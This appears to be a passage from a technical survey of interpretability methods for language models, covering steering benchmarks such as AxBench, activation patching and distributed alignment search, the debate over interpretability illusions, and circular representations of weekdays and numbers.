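A vector can pass all these tests and still be less useful than an instruction in the prompt. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with its alternatives on 500 concepts, using Google's 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat models. They took the concepts from automatically written labels for sparse autoencoder entries and had GPT-4o mini generate examples. Each method that needed training data received 72 texts with the concept and 72 without.

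The benchmark has two parts. In the detection part, a method has to tell whether a text contains the concept. The negative examples include difficult ones that use a related word in another sense. The score is the AUROC.

In the steering part, the model has to follow an ordinary instruction while including the concept in its reply. Another language model gives the reply separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and if any score is 0 the final score is 0, so a method cannot succeed by repeating the concept and ignoring the instruction. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best on five instructions and tested it on five others.

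| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trains a small edit to activations) | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA (trains small additions to the weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
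| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen with labelled data | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Principal component of paired differences | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Principal component of texts with the concept | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 0.912 |

The linear probe detected concepts about as well as the difference in means but steered much worse, as in the experiments on truth. Using labelled data to choose the autoencoder's entry greatly improved detection but not steering. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, which makes the high detection scores less impressive.

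The principal components did poorly at both tasks, although Panickssery and colleagues cite earlier work in which principal components gave vectors similar to the difference in means. Whether the two methods agree depends on what varies most in the data. In differences between matched texts, this may be the concept. But AxBench used only texts with the concept in one version and randomly paired texts in the other, and in both, topic or style may vary more than the concept.

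Wu and colleagues optimised two vectors on outputs. The supervised steering vector, which they trained only to make suitable replies more likely, came last, while ReFT-r1 was the best steering vector. They also trained ReFT-r1 to make such replies more likely, but how strongly it is added during training depends on the text's existing reading along the same direction, and a penalty discourages weak readings elsewhere. Optimising on outputs is therefore not enough for good steering, even though papers that propose such methods usually report that they beat simple averages.

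Prompting's advantage was also larger in the larger model. Its score rose from about 0.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 in the 9-billion-parameter one, whereas ReFT-r1 had similar or lower scores in the larger model. Increasing the steering strength did not solve the problem, because every method then made the model worse at following instructions. In the earlier layers, very strong steering also made the concept less evident.

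AxBench may still understate what steering can do for behaviours such as sycophancy. Its labels tend to describe specific words or topics, and a model can easily follow an instruction to mention a topic. An instruction to stop flattering people may be harder to follow, and prompts and vectors performed more similarly in the experiments with Llama 2. Wrong labels may also have lowered the scores of sparse autoencoders, since a mislabelled entry would look like a failure.

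Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, show that this second concern was justified. They used labelled data to select and describe autoencoder entries, and steering with those entries came close to LoRA on AxBench. But in the original comparison LoRA scored 0.615 and prompting 0.894, so a method that comes close to LoRA is still well behind prompting.

### Different vectors with the same effect

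A vector that changes behaviour as intended may not be the direction the model uses for that behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that researchers cannot identify a unique steering vector from behaviour because some directions have no effect on the output of later layers.

The imaginary network A from the first section illustrates the argument. Its next layer reads activations only along (0, 0, 1). Adding the praise vector v = (1, 2, 2) raises the layer's input by 2, and so does adding (6, −1, 2), which is v plus the ignored vector (5, −3, 0). No test of the network's output could distinguish the two steering vectors, even though their cosine similarity is only 0.42.

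For a real model, Venkatesh and Kurapath approximate the effect of a small addition as

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where o(h) is the list of output logits and J, the Jacobian, is a matrix that describes how each logit responds to each number in the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Any multiple of v₀ would do, which means that infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v.

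The algebra is correct, but the conclusion follows only if some direction has exactly zero effect, whatever the prompt. A model has many more logits than activation dimensions, so every direction could have at least a slight effect through J. Part of the vector also remains identifiable under this argument. In network A, removing everything that doesn't affect the next layer turns both steering vectors into (0, 0, 2). Researchers could in principle do the same in a real model, but they would need to measure J instead of relying on behaviour.

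Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of ignored directions from activations on 200 prompts. The activations varied substantially in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5 3B. They report that up to 94% and 88% of dimensions, respectively, are inactive, although their counts imply about 99% and 94%. More importantly, this measures where activations vary, not what later layers respond to, and they acknowledge that they did not verify that the two coincide. If each prompt contributed one activation, as their definitions suggest, the data could not have varied in more than 199 dimensions in any model.

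In the main experiment, they computed steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness from 50 pairs of prompts each. They then added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to each steering vector and used automatic classifiers to compare the resulting texts. They measured differences with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was between 0.06 and 0.19 for every trait and model. With fifty, it was between 0.08 and 0.29, and three of the ten averages were above 0.2.

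These small differences would be surprising only if the added vectors were large relative to v, and Venkatesh and Kurapath do not report the length of v. If v had length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would turn it by less than 6 degrees, and the model would probably behave almost the same whether or not later layers ignored the addition. If v had length 1, the same addition would turn it by 45 degrees, and the small differences would be much stronger evidence that later layers ignore it.

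A second experiment avoids this problem by adding perpendicular vectors of the same length as v. Its results do not support the idea that later layers ignore these vectors. The table compares how far v moved the logits from their unsteered values with how much further the added perpendicular vector moved them.

| Trait | Llama: v | Llama: addition | Qwen: v | Qwen: addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
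| Formality | 119 | 64 | 44 | 41 |
| Sentiment | 88 | 62 | 68 | 63 |
| Truthfulness | 206 | 121 | 113 | 118 |
| Politeness | 117 | 99 | 53 | 53 |
| Agreeableness | 120 | 85 | 76 | 65 |

The additions had between 0.54 and 1.05 times the effect of v itself. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that adding a perpendicular vector to v changed the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But replacing v removes one vector and adds another, so it moves the activation about √2 times as far. This alone would give a ratio of about 0.71 if every direction mattered equally, and the ratios for Qwen are between 0.67 and 0.73.

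It is also unclear how much the original vectors changed the traits. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot the classifiers' scores at different strengths but give no effect sizes for v compared with no steering. If v barely changed a trait, another vector could match it by having no effect. This may have happened for sentiment in Llama, where v and the first principal component of the same activations had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet steering with either gave texts that scored about the same (d = 0.19). If v made texts noticeably more positive, a vector pointing partly the opposite way should make them more negative. The simplest explanation is that neither had much effect on sentiment.

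In another test, with prompts on new topics and in new genres, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, even on the original kind of prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variance in the classifiers' scores, but d is already divided by the spread, so greater variance alone should not increase it.

Braun's comparison of seven kinds of prompt is better evidence that different vectors can steer a model similarly. For the same behaviour, the prompts produced vectors with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, and the vectors from all seven kinds had a measurable positive effect on average. However, the vectors did not always work on the same inputs. For some pairs of prompt types, one vector was somewhat more likely to steer badly on the inputs where the other steered well. Comparing vectors input by input can therefore distinguish between those with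 the same average effect.

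## Names and facts swapped between prompts

Steering experiments test whether a behaviour becomes more or less common. Swapping part of an activation from one prompt into another allows a stricter test, because researchers can predict which word the model should produce if it computes its answer the way they think it does.

### A swap with a predicted answer

Take two prompts:

- Base: "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to"
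- Source: "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to"

GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, almost always gives the right name a higher probability than the repeated name in prompts like these. A simple causal model of how it does this has two steps. The first step determines whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening sentence, and the second step outputs the name in the other position. The answer is "Mary" in both prompts, but it is the first name in the base, where "John" came second, and the second name in the source, where "John" came first.

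Suppose researchers run the base prompt but use the swap formula from the first section to replace the part of the activation that supposedly stores this position with the same part from the source. The second step then uses "the repeated name came first" and the base's name order, so the model should answer with the base's second name, "John". Both prompts normally lead to "Mary", so a swap that only carried over the source's answer would still produce "Mary".

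This operation is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. If the network and the causal model always agree after such swaps, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that stays correct under interventions. Real networks rarely agree perfectly with a causal model, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the causal model predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the causal model.

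### Learning what to swap

Early studies swapped groups of neurons, which fails if the network spreads a variable over several neurons that also store something else. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs, p and q, are both true (1 for true, 0 for false). It computes

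h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

and answers "true" if the output is positive. The hidden numbers are just the inputs rotated by 20 degrees.

Suppose the base has (p, q) = (0, 1), the source has (1, 1), and we want to swap p. With p from the source and q from the base, both are 1, so the answer should be "true". Swapping the neuron h₁ replaces −0.34 with 0.60, and the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, or "false". If we first rotate the hidden numbers back by 20 degrees, the two coordinates are p and q. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), and the output is 0.08, or "true". The network therefore stores p separately, along a direction rather than in a single neuron.

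In a large network nobody knows the right rotation. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it as follows:

1. Choose a variable in the causal model, a place in the network and a number of dimensions, k.
2. Collect many pairs of base and source inputs, and use the causal model to compute the answer that should follow each swap.
3. Rotate both activations with a matrix R, swap the first k coordinates, rotate back and let the network finish its computation.
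4. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the predicted answers more likely, without changing the network's weights.

In symbols, step 4 minimises

L(R) = −Σ log p(predicted answer | base, source, R)

where the sum runs over all the pairs. A later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), called Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions to swap.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that receives four objects and checks whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two results match. In a network with 16 neurons per layer, swaps of the two intermediate results were 100% accurate in the first layer, while a search through groups of neurons reached only 60%. DAS also gave grounds to reject hypotheses. Accuracy fell to the chance level of 50% in the third layer, and was also at chance for a rival causal model that stores the first object's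 identity.

A subspace can score 100% on this kind of test without storing the concept it appears to store. The same researchers trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that seemed to store the relation between the two words, with 100% accuracy. But a second rotation split this subspace into one part for each word, and swaps of those parts were up to 98% accurate, so the subspace had stored the two words rather than their relation.

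The rotation R can have thousands of adjustable numbers, so it may fit chance patterns in its training data. Geiger and colleagues checked this with untrained networks. DAS stayed at chance in small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because the larger layer gave it more random structure to exploit. Their main tables report accuracy on training data, from the best of three runs. Other work, such as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), scores the rotation on swaps held out from training, which is a much better test.

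### A swap that opens a new pathway

Held-out data cannot detect every problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can produce the right answers by a route that the network does not normally use. Their smallest example takes a number x, computes three hidden numbers (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

so that y = x. Only h₃ carries information to the output. The first number varies with x but has no effect, so they call it disconnected. The second would have an effect but is always 0, so they call it dormant. The table shows what happens when the base is x = 1 and the source is x = 5.

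| Direction of the swap | Hidden numbers afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The swap in the last row appears to succeed only because it changes the dormant number, h₂. The reading along (1, 1, 0) is h₁ + h₂, which is 1 in the base and 5 in the source. That difference comes from the disconnected number, h₁. To raise the reading by 4, the swap adds 2 to each number. Since h₂ has a weight of 2 in the output, the output rises by 4. Replacing both numbers with their source values, instead of swapping along this one direction, would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1.

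Both parts of the swapped activation come from real inputs, but together they give a nonzero h₂, which no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with interventions that push activations outside their normal range in this way. It describes DAS as dividing an activation into subspaces for the causal model's variables and an extra subspace for activity that does not affect behaviour. In the example, h₁ belongs in the extra subspace, but the training objective rewards only correct answers, so it does not push DAS to keep h₁ out of the swap.

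Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and that "name mover" heads in later layers read this position and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to this mechanism. It has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected.

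They used DAS to learn one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They measured how often a swap changed the answer to the wrong name, and how much it reduced the difference between the two names' logits. A reduction of 100% means the model has no preference between the names on average.

| What they swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
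| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part that name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Direction that most shifts the name movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |

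The MLP direction behaves like (1, 1, 0) in the small example. It works much worse without its disconnected part, and swapping the whole activation does not work at all. The residual stream direction passes both checks. It is also similar to the direction in the last row (cosine similarity 0.78), which Makelov and colleagues calculated from the name movers without training on the model's answers.

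Overfitting cannot explain the MLP result, because the test used new names, objects and sentence templates. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two parts of a network that communicate through the residual stream. They concede that the MLP might instead contain two meaningful subspaces whose effects normally cancel out, but think this is unlikely to happen in many MLPs.

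The illusion also affects research on where models store facts. Makelov and colleagues trained directions in the MLPs of GPT2-XL to make it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and these directions failed the same two checks. ROME, a method for editing facts, makes a small change to one MLP's output weights, and Hase and colleagues had found that it works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues closely imitated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 by changing activations along a single direction, but the imitation had almost no effect without the disconnected part of that direction. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact.

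### The reply and what remains

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They consider these effects ordinary facts about the geometry of activations and raise several objections to the evidence.

Their best objection to the experiment on names is that the MLP direction changed only about 4% of answers, while a direction in the residual stream changed 70% in their own replication. They would interpret 4% as a failure to find anything. The logit measure can make a negligible effect look large. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several parts of a network often contribute to one answer, so three parts with an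 effect of this size could together change the answer.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the check for disconnected parts would reject good directions. In the small example, the direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1), which they split into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that a swap using only the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. However, this is because they leave the remainder at its reduced length of 0.45. A swap along a direction should not depend on the length of the vector that describes it. If we rescale the remainder to length one, the hidden numbers become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so h₃ passes. (Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the problem worse, which is incorrect for the swap itself.)

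The small example does not support the check either, because (1, 1, 0) also passes after rescaling. The output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), so removing the disconnected part of any other direction leaves a remainder that points along (0, 2, 1). The check is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, where 768 dimensions affect the output. Wu and colleagues are still right that a large disconnected part does not prove a direction to be spurious. The disconnected part of h₃ has a length of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for (1, 1, 0) scaled to length one.

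Their criticism is stronger for facts, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and did not test it on others. Such a direction only has to produce one particular answer, and many directions could probably do that without revealing how the model recalls facts.

The two groups agree about the residual stream, and Wu and colleagues used DAS to trace where the position information comes from. Swaps were about 11% accurate at the input to layer 8, 48% at its attention output and 69% at the end of the layer. Swaps at any single attention head were 0% accurate, and swaps at the two heads that Wang and colleagues had emphasised were less than 20% accurate together. The position information therefore seems to be spread over many heads, although two of them matter most.

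Even so, a successful swap does not show how the network normally reaches its answer. Makelov and colleagues advise searching for the subspace in the residual stream, which nothing at that token position can bypass, and supporting the result with other kinds of evidence. One way to get such evidence is to choose the subspace without looking at the model's answers. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models name concepts from descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite". They found a subspace whose structure persists from the middle to the late layers, copied its contents from intact prompts into corrupted ones, and compared the effect with that of random subspaces. They conclude that the models' predictions depend on this subspace. Because they did not select it for its effect on the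 output, the swap is less likely to work through a dormant pathway.

### Maps that can fit anything

DAS normally uses a rotation, so it can find a variable only if the network stores it in a linear subspace. The definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map, and a more flexible map might help with concepts that are not linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some restriction on the map, almost any network matches almost any causal model.

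Their theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output;
- the network is large enough to match the structure of the causal model;
- the network solves the task.

The argument depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every input has its own activation, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input, compute whatever variable the causal model needs and put it in the coordinates to be swapped. If every output has an activation that produces it, the map back can then send the swapped coordinates to an activation that gives the predicted answer. The network doesn't have to compute the variable itself, as long as it can produce the answer.

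Sutter and colleagues also showed that maps of this kind can be learned in practice. They repeated the experiment on pairs of equal objects and found that accuracy fell in the third layer with linear maps, as Geiger and colleagues had reported, but was nearly perfect in every layer with nonlinear ones. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the kind of map. Nonlinear maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on untrained networks.

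Sutter and colleagues then tested the task of naming the recipient on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. At every model size, nonlinear maps were 100% accurate for untrained models, which cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Linear maps became more accurate roughly as the model got better at the task. This suggests that linear maps reveal more about the model, although the researchers say they cannot justify this intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they too may learn part of it.

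Flexible probes have the same problem, and held-out data help in both cases. When the training and test sentences shared no names, the nonlinear maps failed, but the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues found worked on the new names. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs.

### Changing a city's country and nothing else

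A useful swap should also leave unrelated information unchanged. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the *RAVEL* benchmark to test this. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose a method claims to have found the subspace for a city's continent in Llama 2. Researchers run a prompt about Paris and swap in that subspace from a prompt about Tokyo. If the prompt asks for the continent of Paris, the answer should change to "Asia". If it asks what people in Paris speak, the answer should still be "French". The benchmark combines two measures:

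score = ½ (share of target answers that change correctly + share of other answers that stay correct)

An edit that did nothing would score about 50%, since no target answer would change and all the others would stay correct. The table shows the average scores for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with each method tested in the layer where it did best.

| Method | Entities not used in training | Prompts not used in training |
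|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| PCA | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Learned selection of neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Learned selection of neurons, trained on both measures | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS, trained on both measures | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The best method clearly beats the others and needs to swap only about 4% of the dimensions. But it scores only 10 to 16 percentage points above an edit that does nothing, and several popular methods do no better than that. The ranking is unsurprising, because DAS trains on swaps like those in the test, whereas PCA and sparse autoencoders learn their directions without information about the attributes. Huang and colleagues used labels only to choose among those directions afterwards.

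Ordinary DAS is not trained to leave other attributes unchanged. When it swapped a city's continent, for example, the time zone changed 62% of the time. Training on both measures greatly reduced such side effects but could not separate country from language or latitude from longitude. All five methods that trained on labels or swaps separated these pairs poorly, so the model probably stores the attributes in each pair together.

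Some of the separations that the benchmark rewards may also be undesirable. A city's country determines its continent, so a model that placed Paris in Japan but still in Europe would score well despite the contradiction. Separation improved with depth for the country attribute, where the share of other answers that stayed correct rose from about 50% in layer 8 to 80% in layer 16. This suggests that the model separates a city's attributes gradually.

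### When an average difference is not enough

In the experiments on truth and sycophancy, the difference in means was usually among the best directions for changing behaviour. Steele, Wen and Han (July 2026) found a case in which it was useless and DAS worked. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, they studied how language models separate facts about the real world from facts about a painting, a belief or a dream. A typical prompt states that a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, and then mentions the cup again.

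They swapped parts of the activation at the word for the object in layer 34 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B, then measured how often the model gave the colour from the painting.

| Subspace | Answers changed to the painting's colour |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 58.3% |
| Difference in means | 58.3% |
| DAS, 1 dimension | 88.3% |
| DAS, 2 dimensions | 96.7% |
| DAS, 4 dimensions | 100% |

Without the random direction as a control, a success rate of 58% for the difference in means would look like good evidence. Steele and colleagues say the baseline is high because a swap in any direction leaks some information about the painting's colour. Over three random seeds, the average success rates were 56% for random directions, 59% for the difference in means and 96% for one-dimensional DAS. In two other models, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B, one dimension was enough for 100% success, though they ran each of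 these tests only once.

Adding the difference in means as a steering vector did no better. It changed 48% of answers, while 20 random directions of the same length changed between 16% and 58%. In a separate check, three single random directions gave results from 2% to 57% under the same procedure, so a comparison with only one of them could have favored either the steering vector or the random direction.

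Steele and colleagues address Sutter's objection. They use only linear maps, report results relative to random subspaces, and test predictions that an overfitted map would probably fail. A subspace they trained on hypothetical statements also worked for beliefs, the past and fiction. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the trained subspace's effect on hypothetical statements, this transfer scored 0.73 in Qwen, 0.89 in Pythia and 0.71 in Falcon3.

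They conclude that the subspace encodes which context the model should read from. In Qwen, however, it may hold the colour the model is about to name. The swap comes only two layers before the end, and three dimensions are enough to distinguish the four colours used in the experiment. A subspace for the colour of the answer would also transfer between beliefs and paintings. It would explain why the difference in means failed, because the colours varied at random and would cancel out in the averages. This explanation is less plausible for Pythia and Falcon3, where the swaps were in middle layers and a single dimension was enough.

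Another of their experiments fits this reading. They gave Qwen a rule for sorting objects by colour, in which blue and green ones went to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. A subspace trained to change the colour the model reported did so every time, but never changed the person it chose. When the subspace was trained to change the person instead, it succeeded every time and also changed the reported colour 32% of the time. DAS can therefore completely control one answer without affecting another that depends on the same fact.

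## Days of the week, numbers and other ordered concepts

Many concepts have ordered values, such as numbers, years and weekdays. A network could represent them by placing larger values further along a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that some language models instead arrange the days of the week in a circle, which keeps Sunday next to Monday. Along a single direction, those two days would lie at opposite ends.

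### Finding the circles

Any two directions span a plane, so Engels and colleagues had to define what makes a feature truly two-dimensional. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active at the same time. Latitude and longitude might be independent, and separate features for two breeds of dog might never be active together. Points on a circle cannot be split in either way. If the circle has radius 1 and a point's first coordinate is 1, its second must be 0, and rotating the axes does not remove this dependence.

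Real activations rarely fit such definitions exactly, so the researchers used two scores. The separability index measures how much information one coordinate gives about the other, at the rotation that minimizes it. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a straight line. A circle should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

Engels and colleagues searched for candidates with sparse autoencoders, which tend to cover a circle with many similar directions. They grouped similar dictionary entries, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, three of 1,000 groups showed the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around a circle. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two scores combined. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months. Few other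 groups had an obvious meaning, and Engels and colleagues do not know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

### Arithmetic on a seven-point circle

If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, day a lies at (cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)) on a circle of radius 1.

| Day | Angle | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | 51° | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | 103° | (−0.22, 0.97) |
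| Thursday | 154° | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | 206° | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | 257° | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | 309° | (0.62, −0.78) |

Moving k days forward means rotating by φ = k × 360°/7:

(x, y) → (x cos φ − y sin φ, x sin φ + y cos φ)

For two days, φ is about 103°, with a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97. The formula maps Saturday to (1, 0), which is Monday, without a special rule for the end of the week.

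Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle with 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. They then intervened on the activation at the name of the day:

1. Train a linear probe to map the activation's first five principal components to the positions in the table.
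2. In a question about Monday, write in the position of another day, such as Friday.
3. Set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions, so that it no longer identifies the day.
4. Check whether the answer changes from Wednesday to Sunday.

In early layers, changing only the activation's position on the circle changed the logits almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about Friday. The circle alone was therefore nearly enough to convey to later layers which day the question mentioned. When Engels and colleagues substituted points at other distances from the centre of Mistral's circle, the results suggested that the angle encodes the day.

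They also tried the plane that the autoencoder had found in layer 8 of Mistral. In that layer it worked slightly less well than the trained probe's plane, putting the new answer's logit ahead of the old one's by 2.01, compared with 2.58 for the probe. But when they used each plane in layer 6, the autoencoder's still put the new answer ahead by 2.32, while the probe's had almost no effect.

A model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, about as many as guessing would get.

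### Adding and comparing numbers

The intervention shows that the circle identifies the day in the question, but not that the model finds the answer by rotating. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B uses another method. When asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

The researchers used distributed alignment search to find the relevant subspaces at the last token, then swapped them between calendar questions and ordinary sums. Swapping from "6+8=" into a question about months should produce "February", the 14th month counting from January. In layer 18, such swaps succeeded about as often as the model normally answers questions about months correctly. Swapping in the other direction, from "six months after August", made the model complete an unrelated sum with 14, or sometimes 114.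 More than 60% of these swaps gave the expected number, counting answers that were 100 too high. The model also distinguished 3 from 15, although both correspond to March and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months.

This is compatible with the earlier experiment. Engels and colleagues changed the day where the question names it, while Feucht and colleagues studied the last token, where the model combines the day with the number. At that token, probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition.

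The addition uses other circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark had previously described numbers as lying on a helix, which advances in one direction while turning in others. A helix that turns once every ten numbers has the coordinates (n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10)). They wrote points on the fitted helix into the activations, much as Engels and colleagues had done with the circle, and concluded that models use the helix for addition.

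Feucht and colleagues found circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. Having several circles helps because neighbouring numbers are close together on the large ones. On a circle of 100, 14 and 15 are only 3.6 degrees apart, but on a circle of 2 they are on opposite sides. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons, do most of the adding. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others reduced it only to 86%.

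For other tasks, a model may ignore the curvature altogether. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct which of two numbers was larger. The activations for numbers lay on a curve, but the model compared them using a single direction for each. An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the residual stream then contains

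x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ convert each number into a distance along its direction. MLP neurons then compare the two distances, first within limited ranges of numbers and then over the whole range.

When Hindupur and colleagues swapped activations from the pair (60, 10) into a run with (3, 10), the model answered 3. The swap transferred the information that the first number was larger, not the number 60. They limit their claim to comparison and accept that addition may depend on the curved structure. A curve in a plot of activations therefore does not show which part of the curve a given computation uses.

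### Line lengths, dates and durations

A model that writes text in lines of fixed width has to determine when the next word won't fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters so far in the line along a curve in the residual stream. Attention heads twist this curve and align it with another representation to compute the space left. In this task, unlike the comparison task, the model does seem to compute with the curve itself.

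Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in how three open models represent bracket depth, code indentation, table position and the size of numbers. Bracket depth and table columns came closest to a one-dimensional arrangement, while the size of numbers had no clear ordered shape. The bracket result is weaker than it looks because, in one of the models, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical and only depth 0 stood apart, which would make one component dominate even if the depths were not in order. Bassi and Tomar also tested their subspaces only by measuring how swaps affected probes, not how they affected the models' output.

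Finding a circle in a plot can also be a matter of choosing the right projection. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, proposed a way to compare possible shapes on equal terms. Each shape implies a distance between any two values. If dates run from 0 to 1 over the year, for example, three shapes imply these distances:

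| Dates | Line | Circle | Separate clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January and 31 December | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 January and 2 July | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

For each shape, the method learns a linear projection of the activations that reproduces its distances as closely as possible. It then measures the error on examples held out from training:

S = Σ (distance in the projection − ideal distance)² / Σ (ideal distance)²

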